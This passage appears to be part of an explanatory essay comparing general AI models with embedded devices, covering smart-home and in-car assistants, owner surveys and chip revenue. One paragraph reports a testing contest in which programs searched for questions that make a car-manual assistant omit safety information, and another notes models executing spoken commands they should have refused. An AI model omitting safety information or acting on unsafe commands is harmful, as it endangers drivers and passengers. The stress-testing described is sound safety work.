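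Large models have made the same kind of mistake. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, sets of instructions that were all impossible in the home it was controlling. GPT-4o never rejected a whole set correctly until the researchers added four worked examples to its prompt, which raised its success rate to 62%. Newer models are much more capable, but this improvement came entirely from a better prompt.

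### Assistants in cars

Mercedes-Benz began adding ChatGPT to its voice control in 2023, and BMW has since adopted Alexa+ technology. A car's assistant has to refuse some requests, such as a child's request to open a door on the motorway. *From Intent to Action* (2026) tested language models on 202 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to carry out a spoken command. Every model carried out at least one command it should not have.

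*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest between programs searching for questions that would make a car-manual assistant leave out safety information. The best program succeeded in 57% of its tests. Ordinary drivers should encounter far fewer failures, since they aren't trying to cause them.

Car owners seem to value reliability more than new abilities. *Owners rate simple tech higher than advanced automation, JD Power finds* (CBT News, 2026) reports on a survey of 68,084 owners of new cars. They were happiest with smart ignition, which starts and stops the vehicle automatically and caused only 2.4 problems per 100 vehicles. Screens for the front passenger caused 21.3 per 100, and 35% of owners who had one had never tried it. The survey supports Weiser's preference for computers that nobody notices, at least for drivers.

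### Where the money goes

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Omdia estimated worldwide microcontroller revenue at about $22.1 billion for all of 2025. At these rates, NVIDIA's data-centre business takes in as much in 19 days as the microcontroller industry did in a year. NVIDIA's revenue from chips used outside data centres, which it calls edge computing, was $8.2 billion in the same quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

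Comparing NVIDIA's revenue with microcontroller sales exaggerates the difference in hardware. NVIDIA's revenue includes networking equipment, and its gross margin is about 75%, so customers pay roughly four times what the products cost to make. But even a quarter of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion is about $27 billion, more than a year of microcontroller sales. The figures also leave out the processors in phones, which run most local models.

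Spending is clearly concentrated in data centres, which is a rough sign that the general capability is there too. Spending does not measure benefit, just as the price of the chip in a brake does not measure how useful the chip is. Some of the spending may also prove mistaken, since investors are paying for what they expect models to do.

### Terminals or complements

The record of these assistants supports two views of what devices contribute. In the first, the general model is the transformative part and the device is only a way for people to reach it. With Alexa+, for example, an Echo speaker bought years earlier could hold a conversation, although its microphone and chips had not changed. The owner could have talked to a similar model through a laptop.

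On the other view, embedded computing is a necessary complement to general AI, because a model's output changes nothing in the physical world until a machine acts on it. In the strict version of the coverage model, if half of all work is physical and general AI models did everything else, total output could only double. Sensors and motors that are already installed might let AI models start on the physical half sooner.

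In an office building with 200 rooms, a general model could read the weather forecast and the meeting calendar each morning and choose a temperature for every room. The owner could try this within days if the rooms already had connected thermostats, but would have to install 200 of them first if the rooms had only dials. The microcontrollers in the thermostats would do the same narrow job as before, but their measurements and settings would be more useful.

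| | If devices are mainly terminals | If devices are necessary complements |
|---|---|---|
| Where large effects appear first | Work that people already do on computers | Also in buildings, factories and power grids with connected equipment |
| Effect of a better model | Similar wherever people can reach it | Larger where it can control more machines |
| Effect of adding sensors and motors | Small | Large once a capable model can use them |
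| Evidence against it | Well-equipped sites gain much more from the same model | Well-equipped sites gain no more than others |

So far, the evidence fits the terminal view better. The clearest gains from general models are in programming, research and other computer work, which needed no new sensors. Siri's access to personal information and apps shows that a weaker model can be useful with the right connections, but most of those connections are to software, not motors.

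The complement view also depends on a general model adding something to the simple programs that devices already use. In the Ontario experiment, a single-purpose feature cut air-conditioning use during expensive hours by 88%. A general model might handle unusual days better, but it could add only a small further saving.

Installed devices also give a model relatively few ways to act, even when there are many of them. Each simulated home in HomeBench has at least 47 devices but offers only about 140 possible actions, such as dimming a lamp or starting a robot vacuum cleaner. A better model would choose among those actions more sensibly, but it still could not do anything beyond them, such as loading the dishwasher. Most microcontrollers have no network connection, so a remote model cannot reach them.

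Through existing devices, general models can therefore gain access to measurements and settings quickly, but physical labour will take much longer. Construction, cleaning and repair will mostly need new machines, including robots with learned control models. Those robots will need embedded computers in their joints and sensors. The chips are already cheap, but building a reliable machine and training a model to use it is harder.
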